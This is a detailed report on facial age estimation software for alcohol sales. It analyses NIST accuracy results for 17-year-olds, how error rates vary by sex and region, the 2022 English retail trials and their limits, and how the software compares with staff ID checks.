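A customer in that last position will soon learn that the machine lets them through. The 19 sales in the worked example could therefore go to a handful of teenagers rather than 19 different ones. Friends may well send these teenagers to the till, too. If those who succeed come back more often than those who fail, the share of attempts that succeed will rise above the 1.9 per cent measured on a cross-section of 17-year-olds.

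The shop can limit retries by allowing one scan per purchase and holding the sale until the attendant arrives. It should also find out how the software handles a series of video frames. A till that releases the sale as soon as any frame produces an estimate of 25 or more gives the customer dozens of tries in a few seconds. Averaging the frames reduces the effect of a single high estimate. NIST's results do not show how much retries matter in practice, because Hanaoka and colleagues excluded sessions in which a person can present their face again.

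### How many of the attempts come from minors

The false positive rate is the share of under-age attempts to buy that succeed. The number of illegal sales also depends on how many such attempts there are, which varies by shop, hour and product.

Suppose that 17-year-olds make 1 per cent of 10,000 attempts to buy alcohol, and adults make the rest. With idemia-002 at T = 25, the shop makes about two illegal sales and asks 1,386 adults for ID. Raising T to 28 prevents 1.2 of the illegal sales and adds 535 checks on adults. That is roughly 450 extra checks for each sale prevented, or nearly four hours of staff time if a check takes half a minute. With yoti-003, which makes more errors that the higher threshold can remove, each sale prevented requires only about 120 extra checks. If 17-year-olds make 0.1 per cent of the attempts, the number of extra checks per sale prevented rises tenfold for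 both algorithms.

A quiet village shop and a supermarket next to a sixth-form college could therefore reasonably choose different values of T with the same software. For the same reason, a low count of illegal sales does not show that the software is accurate, since perhaps few teenagers tried to buy. The share of customers who are teenagers can also change, because teenagers may avoid a shop if they hear its cameras are strict, or come from across town if they hear they are lenient.

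### When the fallback check fails

Hanaoka lists fallbacks, such as the attendant's ID check, as outside the scope of NIST's tests, but the shop has to count their errors with the software's. If q is the chance that the software passes a 17-year-old, and r is the chance that the fallback fails to stop one, then:

chance of an illegal sale = q + (1 − q) × r

The fallback can fail because the ID is borrowed or forged, or because a busy attendant approves the sale without looking. Suppose this happens with one under-age customer in ten. With idemia-002, the chance of an illegal sale is then 11.7 per cent at T = 25 and 10.6 per cent at T = 28. Raising T by three years barely helps, because most of the illegal sales come from the fallback. Halving the failure rate r to 5 per cent would cut the chance at T = 25 to 6.8 per cent, so this shop would do better to train its attendants than to raise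 T.

Raising T can backfire because it sends more adults to the same attendant, who may then check each of them less carefully. If r starts at 5 per cent, the benefit of raising T from 25 to 28 with idemia-002 disappears once the extra work pushes r above about 6.1 per cent. For yoti-003, the break-even point is 9.6 per cent, so raising T is less risky with the weaker algorithm.

The kind of check the attendant makes matters as much as how carefully they make it. A passport gives evidence of age that does not depend on how old the customer looks. If attendants can instead approve anyone who looks over 25 to them, they are making a second estimate from the same face, and a 17-year-old who looks 24 to the software has a good chance of looking 25 to a person. In that case r is highest for the customers who came closest to passing the first time. The shop could also let the attendant stop a sale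 that the software has approved. An illegal sale would then require both to be wrong, but the camera would save less staff time.

If one in ten of the adults idemia-002 flags for an ID check at T = 25 isn't carrying ID, and the attendant follows the rule, the shop turns away 14 in every 1,000 lawful customers.

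## How accurate are the estimators near the legal age, and for whom do they fail?

At a challenge age of 25, the best estimators in the US government's tests let through about 2 in 100 seventeen-year-olds, and the worst about half. The pass rates in the worked example came from the same tests, which NIST opened to developers in 2023 and still runs. These tests are the largest independent source of evidence on the software, but a single score can mislead a shop because it depends heavily on whose faces NIST counted and what kind of camera took the pictures.

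### How NIST runs its tests

Any developer in the world can enter NIST's test for free, at most once every four months. According to NIST's instructions to participants, the developer signs an agreement, runs its software through a validation package to make sure it behaves the same on NIST's computers, then encrypts it and sends it in. NIST treats the software as a black box and keeps the test photographs to itself, according to Hanaoka. These results have an advantage over a vendor's own because developers cannot train on the test images.

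However, the algorithms are prototypes, and Hanaoka and colleagues warn that they may not be available as finished products. A shop that sees a NIST score in a brochure should ask whether its tills would run the version NIST tested.

The tests use about eleven million photographs from four collections, which NIST describes in its report cards:

| Collection | Source | Typical condition |
|---|---|---|
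| Visa | US consulates in Mexico | 252 × 300 pixels; some are photographs of printed photographs |
| Mugshot | US police, after an arrest | Often 480 × 640 pixels; fairly standard frontal pose |
| Application | Interviews at US immigration offices | 300 × 300 pixels; plain background, glasses off |
| Border | Webcams at US border crossings | 240 × 300 pixels; heads often turned, faces often badly lit |

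NIST publishes many scores from these photographs, and two of them appear most often in the trade press. The first is an MAE that averages 26 figures, one for each sex at each of 13 ages, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. The ages run from 18 to 30, according to the vendor Innovatrics' account of its own results. This MAE therefore includes nobody too young to buy alcohol in Britain.

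The Challenge 25 false positive rate is the more useful measure for a till. In NIST's August 2025 tables, the rate for each year of age comes from Application images and is an average across 12 groups, one for each combination of two sexes and six regions of birth. Each group counts equally, whatever its share of a shop's customers.

### Progress since 2014

In 2014 the best algorithm had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years on the visa photographs. When NIST ran six new algorithms on the same photographs in 2024, the best had an error of 3.1 years, and five of the six beat the 2014 winner.

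The Challenge 25 rate fell faster, at least at first:

| Update | Lowest share of 17-year-olds passed at T = 25 | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 4.7% | Incode |
| October 2024 | 2.4% | Idemia |
| August 2025 | 1.9% | Idemia |
| May 2026 | 1.7% | Dermalog |

The last figure comes from Biometric Update, which reported it as 0.017 ± 0.010. It almost certainly covers 17-year-olds in Application images, because the Challenge 25 rates reported for earlier rounds match NIST's averages for that group. The margin is one percentage point either way, so the figure is not clearly better than the 2.4 per cent of October 2024. The leaders may have stopped improving, or the test may be too small to show the improvement.

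Developers with less accurate algorithms have been catching up. Dermalog's previous algorithm passed 15.2 per cent of 17-year-olds in the August 2025 results, about nine times as many as its new one. A shop that rejected a product a year ago might have to reconsider it.

NIST has continued to add results since May. It issued a report card for a new entrant, the US firm Bynn Intelligence, on 3 July (NIST, 2026), and Rijo dates the latest update to 29 July. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, stressed that the rankings change with the ages, groups, image resolution and thresholds a buyer cares about.

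Yoti's results show how much an algorithm's ranking can depend on the measure used. The algorithm it submitted in September 2024 had the lowest average error for children aged 13 to 16, at 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. But at Challenge 25 it passed 7.2 per cent of 17-year-olds, three times as many as Idemia's algorithm from the same period. A website sorting younger teenagers into age groups might well choose Yoti's algorithm, but an off-licence would have had good reason to choose Idemia's.

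### The last years before 18

The August 2025 results cover 33 algorithms. At a challenge age of 25, the share of 17-year-olds who passed ranged from 1.9 per cent to 52 per cent, with a median of 7.8 per cent. Only four algorithms passed fewer than 3 per cent of them, and fifteen passed more than 10 per cent.

The algorithms differ far more in their false positive rates than in their mean absolute error (MAE). In NIST's 2014 study, the worst algorithm's average error was about twice that of the best. The gap was not much larger in 2025, when MAE ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years for people aged 18 to 24 in Application images, but the false positive rates at age 17 differed 27-fold.

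Every algorithm made more of these errors as the customer approached 18:

| Share passed at T = 25 | Age 14 | Age 15 | Age 16 | Age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-002 (lowest at 17) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| regula-000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| yoti-003 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| ondato-001 (median at 17) | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| hzailu-001 (highest at 17) | 24.6% | 33.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% |

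Some increase is unavoidable, because an older teenager needs a smaller overestimate to pass. The result in the bottom row is harder to excuse, because that algorithm estimated about a quarter of 14-year-olds to be 25 or over.

A rate for "under-18s" therefore depends on how many younger children the tester included. Hanaoka and colleagues caution that a test set with the wrong mix of ages will give unrepresentative results. Using Application images and the same challenge age throughout, they report false positive rates for idemia-002 of 0.2 per cent for boys aged 14 to 17, 0.9 per cent for girls aged 14 to 17, and 1.9 per cent for 17-year-olds of both sexes. A sales team could accurately quote the first figure, but the last is more useful to a shop, because 17-year-olds are the most likely to get through and probably the most likely to try.

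Including small children in the average error makes the estimators look even more accurate. On the Mexican visa photographs, the most accurate algorithm had an MAE of 0.34 years for babies under one and 3.5 years for 30-year-olds.

### Girls pass more often than boys

At T = 25, 30 of the 33 algorithms passed a larger share of girls than boys among 14- to 17-year-olds. Some gaps were wide, with yoti-003 passing 5.6 per cent of girls and 0.8 per cent of boys, and Dermalog's older algorithm, dermalog-002, passing 16.7 per cent of girls and 3.4 per cent of boys. The three exceptions, from Daon and Neurotechnology, were not among the more accurate products.

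An algorithm that tends to give women higher estimates would produce this pattern. It would also send fewer adult women than men for an ID check, and the May 2026 results show some sign of that. Biometric Update reported that Entrust's new algorithm had a false negative rate of 6.0 per cent for women and 12.8 per cent for men.

Make-up is an obvious possible cause, but NIST did not measure its effect, and unbalanced training data could also produce the gap between girls and boys. For a shop, the size of the gap matters more than its cause, because if girls make most of the under-age attempts at a branch, an average over both sexes will understate the number who get through.

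### Differences by region of birth

Hanaoka and colleagues also compared people born in East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, South Asia, South-East Asia and East Asia. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds from three of these regions who passed at T = 25.

| | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
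| idemia-002 | 3% | 1.3% | 3% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| innovatrics-001 | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| yoti-003 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| dermalog-002 | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5.4% | 6% |
| neurotechnology-000 | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |

Innovatrics-001 passed 4.8 per cent of 17-year-olds on average, which was better than most. But it passed about one in six girls born in East Africa and no boys born in Eastern Europe. In a group of 17-year-old buyers split equally between girls and boys, it would pass about 9.5 per cent if all were born in East Africa and about 1 per cent if all were born in Eastern Europe.

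The groups with no recorded errors could still have a true error rate of nearly 1 per cent. NIST's margins of error suggest that each of the smaller groups contained only a few hundred people, and a true rate that high could produce no errors among 350. The 17 per cent figure has a margin of error of four percentage points either way, so the gap is clearly real.

Different algorithms fail for different groups. Dermalog-002 passed far more East European girls than East African ones, while neurotechnology-000 did worst on African boys, passing 84 per cent of the 17-year-olds born in West Africa. Software that works well for one minority may work badly for another, so a shop has to look up the results for the groups that live nearby, as far as NIST covers them.

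None of the countries listed in the report cards is in Western Europe, the Caribbean or the Middle East, so most customers of a British supermarket belong to no group in the table. White British customers may resemble the East European group more than any other. If so, the average over six regions could overstate the estimators' errors for them, but NIST has not tested this.

**Why NIST does not use skin tone.** NIST uses region of birth as a rough proxy for ethnicity; a person born in Nairobi may have Indian grandparents. It had region of birth on file for many of the people photographed, but would have had to estimate skin tone from the images, which Hanaoka and colleagues consider technically problematic. The same skin can look lighter or darker depending on the lighting and exposure. Their main objection is that skin tone is only one of the features that could affect an estimate. The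 shape of the jaw, cheekbones, eyebrows and nose also varies between populations, and any of these may affect an algorithm's estimates. A comparison by skin tone alone could miss those effects or wrongly attribute them to skin tone.

Because of this choice, the results cannot show which feature caused an error. If an algorithm overestimates the ages of East African girls, its developer knows to collect more of their faces, but not which features led to the error.

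NIST summarises regional differences in error rates with a Gini coefficient, which can mislead. The coefficient is 0 if the error rate is the same in every region and approaches 1 if all the errors fall on one region. Among 17-year-old boys, idemia-002 had the worst score of all 33 algorithms, 0.75, although it passed no more than 3 per cent of the boys from any region. Hzailu-001 had one of the best scores, 0.15, because it did badly everywhere, passing between 34 and 68 per cent of the boys from each region. The coefficient measures only how unevenly the errors fall, so a buyer also needs to look at the error rates.

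The gaps seem to be narrowing. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported that ROC's February 2026 algorithm had an MAE of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any entry. In May, a newer Innovatrics algorithm brought the company's MAE below 3.5 years for both men and women from East Africa. These average errors do not show how many 17-year-old East African girls the newer algorithm would let through.

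### Webcams and glasses

The software looks more accurate on Application images because an official took them in an office against a plain wall. The Border images show a similar population but were taken with a much worse set-up, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much a poor camera reduces accuracy.

For people aged 18 to 24, 22 of the 33 algorithms had a higher MAE on the Border images, nine had a lower one and two showed no difference. Idemia-002's MAE rose only from 2.6 to 2.7 years, while that of Jumio's algorithm rose from 3.4 to 5.6. The share of images for which Jumio's algorithm could not produce an estimate also rose, from 0.2 to 4.3 per cent.

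A modest rise in average error can accompany a large rise in illegal sales. The mean absolute error of yoti-002 rose by about a quarter, from 3.5 years to 4.4. According to Biometric Update, the Challenge 25 false positive rate of what appears to be the same algorithm rose from 7.2 per cent on Application images to 19.0 per cent on Border images.

Innovatrics presents the Border images as the equivalent of a kiosk, which is reasonable because both involve a fixed camera and a person who is not focused on it. A modern checkout camera would probably capture more detail, as the Border images average only 38 pixels between the eyes. However, an immigration officer operates the border webcam and can tell a traveller to look up, while nobody does this at a self-checkout. A cautious shop would plan with the Border figures until it had its own.

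Hanaoka and colleagues have not separated the effects of blur, exposure and head angle, so the comparison does not show exactly what goes wrong. According to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, NIST has since begun to report MAE by the distance between the pupils in mugshots. This should at least isolate the effect of resolution.

To measure the effect of glasses, NIST compared border webcam photographs of the same travellers with and without them. Four of the six algorithms in the first round made larger errors with glasses, for both men and women. Some estimated too high and others too low. If the software estimates too high, a 17-year-old could put on glasses to pass as an adult, while if it estimates too low, more adults who wear glasses will be asked for ID.

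The immigration offices had people take their glasses off, so the Challenge 25 rates from Application images don't cover anyone wearing glasses. A shop could ask customers to do the same, but this would take time and annoy some of them.

### What the tests leave out

NIST's tests use stored photographs, none of them taken at tills, so they don't cover live use. They also leave out disguises, cosmetics and deliberate attacks. The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower than the measured rate.

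A live system might do better than the tests suggest, because it can take another picture or average the estimates from several. Hanaoka and colleagues plan to examine whether short video clips give more accurate results than single photographs.

Under-age customers may get past the estimators more often than the measured rate suggests. The 17-year-olds in the Application images had come for an immigration interview and had no reason to look 25. A girl who tries to buy vodka has probably thought about how old she looks, and may have put on make-up to look older. She is also more likely to try if people often take her for older than she is.

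The vendors' trade association has argued that NIST's absolute error figures are misleading because its images differ so much from those in real use, Biometric Update reported. This objection is fair for a company whose customers take selfies on good phones, but much weaker for a supplier to shops, where images may look more like those from the border webcam.

### Vendors' own figures and the Australian trial

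Yoti publishes much lower error rates than NIST measured. CaraComp's *Age Verification Face Scan* (2026), an article from a face-recognition vendor, reports that Yoti's 2025 white paper gives error rates for 13- to 17-year-olds of 0.1 per cent with a threshold of 25 and 0.7 per cent with 22. On NIST's Application images, yoti-003 passed an average of 3.3 per cent across ages 14 to 17 with a threshold of 25.

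Yoti's inclusion of 13-year-olds, who are easier to classify, explains very little of the gap between its figure and NIST's. Even if yoti-003 had passed no 13-year-olds, NIST's average over the five ages would still be 2.7 per cent, 27 times Yoti's figure. NIST's equal weighting of regions does not account for the gap either, since yoti-003 passed 5 per cent of 17-year-old girls from Eastern Europe, its best region in the table.

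The pictures probably explain more, since Yoti trained its network mainly on phone images. The company may also have tested a different version of its software, and it was evaluating its own product, whereas NIST has none to sell. The 0.1 per cent figure holds only for Yoti's own test conditions.

Secondhand summaries can also obscure which age group a figure applies to. CaraComp, relying on another company's summary, says that leading systems in NIST's tests are off by 1.88 to 2.7 years on average for ages 13 to 24. The lower figure matches Yoti's October 2024 result for ages 13 to 16, so the range seems to combine results for different age groups. It also doesn't show how often a 17-year-old is estimated to be 25 or older.

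The British testing company Age Check Certification Scheme ran Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial for the Australian government and reported on it in 2025. The trial tested products on live participants, including school pupils, so it covered some factors that NIST leaves out, such as how people hold a device and how a product handles a bad picture. It concluded that age assurance could work in Australia, but this conclusion covered many methods besides facial estimation.

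The trial also dealt mainly with online services, at a time when Australia was preparing a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Software will make many more mistakes separating 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds than it would under Challenge 25, which allows a seven-year margin for error. Software that can tell adults from young children may still fail to identify a 17-year-old at a till.

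## What happened when shops tried them, and do they do better than staff?

In 2022, about 99,800 supermarket customers in England let a camera or phone app check their age. The shops reported no sales to minors, but nobody had sent minors to attempt a purchase. The trials therefore provide good evidence about whether customers will use the technology, but very little about how often it lets a 17-year-old buy wine. Comparing it with staff requires other research on how well people judge age and how often they ask for proof.

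### Nine trials in England

The Home Office and the Office for Product Safety and Standards, the UK's product regulator, set up a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies try new methods on real customers under official supervision. The Home Office's *Details of the trials* (2022) describes nine trials, of which five used facial age estimation and four tested other ways of proving age.

| Trial | Where | What customers used | When |
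|---|---|---|---|
| Asda | Self-checkouts in Pudsey and Stevenage | Yoti face estimate or app | January to June 2022 |
| Co-op | Self-checkouts in four Manchester shops | Yoti face estimate | November 2021 to June 2022 |
| Morrisons | Self-checkouts in three Leeds shops | Yoti face estimate or app | February to June 2022 |
| Tesco | Collection lockers in a Tiverton car park | Yoti face estimate | February to June 2022 |
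| Innovative Technology | Three Bestway shops in Leeds | Face estimate from a stand-alone unit | February to May 2022 |
| 1account | A nightclub in Camberley | Digital ID app | February to June 2022 |
| MBJ Technology | 13 bars and night venues in Liverpool | Digital ID app | January to June 2022 |
| Fujitsu and Nottingham Trent University | Bars, venues and shops in Nottingham | Digital ID app for students | January to May 2022 |
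| FinGo | A pop-up bar in Manchester | Finger-vein scan linked to an ID | Selected days in June 2022 |

The mandatory licensing condition on proof of age stayed in force throughout the sandbox, according to the Home Office's *Key learning from the trial* (2022), and staff remained on hand. Attendants still checked anyone the camera put below the challenge age, although customers inside the shops could try again with Yoti's app. Innovative Technology's unit advised the operator with a red or green light but did not control the till, and the operator made the decision.

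The Home Office gives the challenge age as 25 in all five face-estimation trials, but the retailers' own account, the Retail of Alcohol Standards Group's *RASG Sandbox Evaluation* (2023), reports settings between 25 and 30. Some shops seem to have changed their setting during the trials, because RASG mentions early frustration with one that may have been too high and says take-up rose once the retailers corrected it. The published totals therefore mix several challenge ages, which matters because moving from 25 to 28 can cut an estimator's false positives by more than half.

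### Who used the cameras

The 99,800 users made up about 46 per cent of customers who bought age-restricted products other than tobacco at the trial tills and lockers. Yoti's *Exploring how facial age estimation improves the self-checkout experience* (2023) cites the same figure as a sign that customers are open to the technology, which seems fair for something new and optional. RASG called use of the app "negligible" compared with the face estimate, so nearly all the users chose the estimate.

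Nobody established why the other 54 per cent preferred a member of staff. RASG thought it reasonable to assume that customers below the challenge age would skip the camera, because it could only send them to the attendant anyway. If so, the people most likely to expose an error were underrepresented among those who used the camera.

The cameras saved staff work. Asda told Yoti that its attendants handled 35,218 fewer checks, or about 314 a day. If each check takes half a minute, that saved a little over two and a half hours a day across its trial shops. At first, though, the workload went up because customers needed help with the new screens.

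The retailers had also hoped for less abuse of staff. RASG found "no perceivable impact on staff safety and security", and said it had too little data to tell whether the technology reduces violence. It still argued that fewer ID requests should mean fewer arguments, which may be right, but the trials did not show it.

**Digital ID apps** did much worse. The Home Office reported "very low take up" in most of those trials. At the Camberley nightclub, customers downloaded 1account's app 921 times in five months, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government completes trials of age estimation technology*. Only 563 people used it to get in, 422 of them just once. Nearly 90 per cent of the 288 users surveyed preferred it to the club's existing ID scanner.

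Customers have to set up an app in advance with an official document, but they can use a camera without any preparation. Yoti also complained that the Home Office had restricted its advertising of the app. The 2022 figures are probably a poor guide to demand for digital proof of age now that shops in England and Wales may lawfully accept it. Some trials also tested whether technology shortens queues at the door, but the Home Office called the results inconclusive and noted that speed depended on phone batteries and wifi.

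### What went wrong

Sunlight and shop lighting both caused failed scans. Yoti reported that some self-checkouts obtained an age in over 90 per cent of cases despite cheap cameras and small images, so almost one attempt in ten may have failed. Tills placed close together also caused problems, because other shoppers appeared in the background. Some customers could not find the camera, and others ran out of time before the screen moved on.

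The self-checkout cameras could not capture customers who were 1.5 metres tall or shorter, or customers in wheelchairs. These customers had to wait for staff, whatever their age. RASG recommended repositioning the cameras or fitting wider lenses.

The most serious fault stopped two retailers' trials for five weeks. RASG described it only as a "previously unidentified configuration issue", and staff checked ages themselves while Yoti investigated. The evaluation also recommends a remote off switch in case "another anti-spoofing loophole" turns up, and Yoti wrote that it upgraded its defences against spoofing, or presentation attacks, during the trials. Somebody apparently found a way to fool the camera, although neither RASG nor Yoti says so outright.

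Some participants were less enthusiastic than others. ECR Group's *Age Verification at Self Checkout*, which draws lessons for retailers from the Co-op's trial, covers the technology under the heading "Not a Slam Dunk!"

### "No under-age sales"

Claims about the trials' best-known result grew stronger as people repeated them. RASG wrote that "no underage sales were identified" among the 99,800 users. Yoti wrote in its report that there were "no reported sales" to under-age customers. Hurst wrote in the Euronews article *Trial of a face scanner that estimates your age* that no under-age customers "were able to buy" restricted products at the self-checkout. AVPA, the vendors' trade association, spoke of the trials' "comprehensive success". Yoti later told Canada's parliament that the Home Office had concluded that age estimation is effective in preventing sales to minors.

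The Home Office's summary states that the trials "did not assess accuracy of the technology". The Home Office took the take-up figures as a sign of demand, which it called an "appetite for digital age assessment".

The difference matters because a wrongly released sale looks like any other, so nobody finds out unless an attendant notices. If 100 of the 99,800 users had been 17, about seven of them would have passed at a challenge age of 25 and two at 28, at the rates NIST later measured for yoti-003. The shops could have made those sales and still truthfully reported that they had identified none.

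Two retailers sent 18- and 19-year-olds to make test purchases, with 20 attempts at a challenge age of 28 and 30 attempts at a challenge age of 30. The software correctly referred the tester to staff every time. In one respect this is a harder test than a shop needs, because an 18-year-old is more likely to pass for 28 than a 17-year-old is.

But with only 50 attempts, a true error rate of up to 5.8 per cent would be compatible with no errors at the 95 per cent confidence level, even if each attempt had involved a different person. If a few testers made all the visits, the result covers only their faces. None of the attempts used a challenge age of 25, which is the setting in the government's description and the one Yoti recommends for detecting under-18s.

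RASG also concluded that the technology was more accurate and consistent than staff, but its evaluation gives no before-and-after rates to support this, and no staff judged the same customers as the camera. The retailers wanted the law changed, and Yoti had a product to sell. They may still be right, but the Home Office, which had less at stake, drew a much weaker conclusion from the same trials.

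Innovative Technology's results were opinions. Computer Weekly's *Innovative Technology deploys age estimation tech in shops and pubs* reported the company's claim that 70 per cent of staff who used its units found them effective, and that 75 per cent believed they deterred under-18s from trying to buy. Bestway later installed the units permanently in some of its shops, which suggests it found them useful, but a device can help a nervous cashier without being especially accurate.

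### What a test would have needed

To measure how often the cameras let minors through, the trials needed minors whose ages the organisers knew. The organisers could have asked police and councils, who already send supervised under-age volunteers into shops, to do the same at the trial tills. The volunteers would have had to try to buy with the system set to the challenge age the shop meant to use, in the shop's ordinary lighting and at busy times.

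The trials would also have needed many different minors. If 149 had tried to buy and the software had passed none of them, the organisers could have said with 95 per cent confidence that it passes fewer than 2 per cent of such customers. Repeat visits by the same few teenagers would not have been enough, because part of the software's error is specific to each face and recurs on every visit.

Comparing the cameras with staff requires a second group of test visits, to similar tills without a camera. Ideally the organisers would decide at random which days the camera was on, so that the same shops, attendants and testers appeared in both groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling a shop that stops 80 per cent of minors from one that stops 90 per cent, they would need about 200 visits in each group. The five-week pause was a chance to make a rough version of this comparison, because staff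 went back to checking everyone by eye. Test purchases before, during and after the pause would have shown whether the cameras made a difference.

The organisers should also record separately whether the camera flagged the minor and whether the attendant then asked for ID, because a failure at each step needs a different remedy. Under the government's present position, shops in England and Wales could not run such a trial for alcohol. The nearest opportunity may be in Cumbria and Lancashire, where McConvey reported that police have been giving estimation devices to businesses that fail test purchases. Repeat visits there would be informative only if compared with visits to similar businesses without the device, because a shop that has just been caught will probably be more careful anyway.

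### Pilots abroad

The most informative foreign pilot is in Norway. Vinmonopolet, the state alcohol retailer, put a kiosk in its Oslo City shop in 2026 and invited customers to scan their faces and then enter their real age. Smart Eye, which owns the firm that developed the software, reports in *Can AI Help Verify Age?* (2026) that in the first month the system approved nobody under 25 and almost everyone over 40. By June customers had completed more than 1,000 scans, and the company expected the pilot to run until October.

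Comparing each estimate with a stated age is a clear improvement on the English trials, but the participants were volunteers, nobody checked the ages they typed in, and a teenager at a kiosk has nothing to gain by looking older. Smart Eye did not say how many of the scans were of under-25s, so "nobody" could mean none of 300 or none of 12. It also left out customers between 25 and 40, who include most of the adults a camera would delay unnecessarily. Vinmonopolet has little room to improve, as its own controls put its staff's accuracy at 97 per cent.

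Elsewhere, the published information is mostly about installation. The till maker StrongPoint put Yoti's software into self-checkouts at a shop in Keila, Estonia, for alcohol and tobacco sales. Customers who pass the age check collect their cigarettes from a dispenser on the way out.

In Lithuania, the supermarket chain Iki planned a four-week pilot in Vilnius to try to halve staff age checks, according to Biometric Update's *Strongpoint deploys Yoti facial age estimation for Lithuania supermarket trial*. Iki's chief executive said about 40 per cent of interruptions at its self-checkouts were waits for an age check. StrongPoint said the Lithuanian tills analyse the face inside the device, whereas the Estonian ones convert it into data points and send those to a server.

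Germany seems to have gone furthest towards ordinary use. The supermarket group EDEKA had the checkouts in Waltershofen and at two sites in Stuttgart before bringing them to Düsseldorf, according to Biometric Update's *Diebold Nixdorf self-checkout with Yoti age check arrives in Düsseldorf*. EDEKA is presumably satisfied with how the tills work, since it keeps adding sites, but we can't tell from this how many minors they let through. Yoti's 2023 report also lists pilots in Poland, the Czech Republic and the United States, but gives no results for them.

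### How well people judge a teenager's age

People usually think teenagers are older than they are. Norja, Karlsson and colleagues (2021), in *How old was she?*, asked 869 people, most of them young women in Finland, to estimate ages from photographs of 12- to 18-year-olds. The estimates were 3.51 years too high on average. Men overestimated by more than women did, and smiles and make-up made the teenagers seem older. Norja and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Egan and Cordan, in which visitors to bars and cafés overestimated the ages of 17-year-old girls by 3.5 years.

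Selling alcohol for a living appears to help people judge age. Kask and Tael-Öeren (2017), in *How Young/Old Does One Look?*, showed the same photographs to 20 Estonian shop and bar workers and to 20 people who had never sold alcohol. The table gives the average overestimate in years.

| | Sellers, neutral face | Sellers, smiling face | Others, neutral face | Others, smiling face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
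| Aged 17 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Aged 18 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Aged 19 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Kask and Tael-Öeren point out that asking for ID amounts to training, because sellers keep finding out whether they guessed the buyer's age correctly. They recommended raising the age at which shops ask for ID, as Challenge 25 does.

The margin has to be wide because the average seller took a 17-year-old for 20 or 21, so a challenge age of 21 would have left almost no room for error. With a challenge age of 25, if the sellers' averages follow a bell curve, between 5 and 13 per cent of sellers would still put these 17-year-olds at or above it, depending on whether the teenager smiled. For the other group, the share is between 19 and 26 per cent. These numbers are rough because they come from only three 17-year-old faces, and single judgements vary more than averages do.

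The best software seems to do better than the sellers. With the threshold set at 25, idemia-002 passed 1.9 per cent of 17-year-olds in NIST's tests. The median algorithm passed 7.8 per cent, which is within the sellers' range. The photographs differed, so the results are not directly comparable. Good software probably judges teenagers' ages better than most staff do, but mediocre software may not.

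Skill also varies widely between people. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants were told that their AI tool could correctly judge whether someone was over 21 about 76 per cent of the time. The paper describes this as better than most humans but worse than the very best.

### How often staff ask for ID

Staff have to ask for ID as well as judge age. The firm Serve Legal sends 18- and 19-year-olds into shops to test whether staff ask them for ID, as Challenge 25 requires. A shop passes if staff ask. In 2025 the pass rate for alcohol was 79 per cent, the firm's chief executive wrote in Convenience Store. In another set of the firm's figures, also published in Convenience Store, the pass rate was 82 per cent for convenience stores and 78 per cent for supermarkets.

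Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Retail technology innovations expose risk of underage sales* (2021) reports that, in Serve Legal's tests with restricted goods of all kinds, staff asked for ID on 73 per cent of 8,000 self-checkout visits and 79 per cent of 13,150 visits to an ordinary till. Chance can't explain the gap over so many visits, but the two groups may have involved different shops. The self-checkout figure is the more relevant baseline for a supermarket considering a camera.

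Tests with real minors are rarer and much smaller. On 22 August 2026, police cadets tried to buy alcohol in nine Cheltenham shops and succeeded in four (Cheltenham Borough Council, *Alcohol test purchase operation conducted in collaboration with Gloucestershire Constabulary*, 2026). Because there were only nine visits, the shops' true failure rate could be anywhere from about 14 to 79 per cent.

American studies of self-checkouts have produced conflicting results. Clapp and Martell, in *Self-Checkout Supermarket Lanes*, sent young-looking adults to 216 randomly chosen supermarkets in southern California, and staff failed to ask for ID on only 8.4 per cent of visits. Alcohol Justice, a campaign group, cites a 2017 study in which under-age shoppers succeeded at self-checkouts nearly nine times out of ten. Clapp and Martell's study is the safer guide to ordinary shops because it sampled them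 at random, but it dates from around 2010 and all its testers were old enough to buy.

Many of these failures are probably due to tiredness and pressure rather than misjudged age. Serve Legal found a gap of 8 per cent between morning and evening pass rates, and lower rates at weekends, when more temporary staff are working. Eighteen-year-olds look about the same age whatever the time or day, so misjudged age is a less likely explanation for these differences.

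An older British study by Willner and colleagues, which Kask and Tael-Öeren summarise, supports the same conclusion. Sellers who saw photographs overestimated boys' ages by only six months, yet 77 per cent of the 16-year-old boys who tried to buy alcohol succeeded. Most of the sellers must have either not looked properly or not wanted to ask. Sellers overestimated girls' ages by two and a half years, so honest mistakes could explain more of the sales to girls.

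### Why the two rates do not compare

Serve Legal's pass rate of 79 per cent and NIST's false positive rate of 2 per cent do not show that staff fail ten times as often as the software, because the two rates measure different things. NIST measures how often an estimator judges a 17-year-old in a photograph to be 25 or over. A shop fails Serve Legal's test when its staff, working amid queues and distractions, don't ask an 18- or 19-year-old for ID. Because these testers are adults, a failed test is a breach of the shop's policy and not an illegal sale.

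If attendants fail to stop 21 per cent of the minors they deal with, and still do so after a camera is installed, even the best algorithm would slightly increase the share of minors who get through. The camera would pass 1.9 per cent and the attendants would miss 21 per cent of the rest, for a total of 22.5 per cent.

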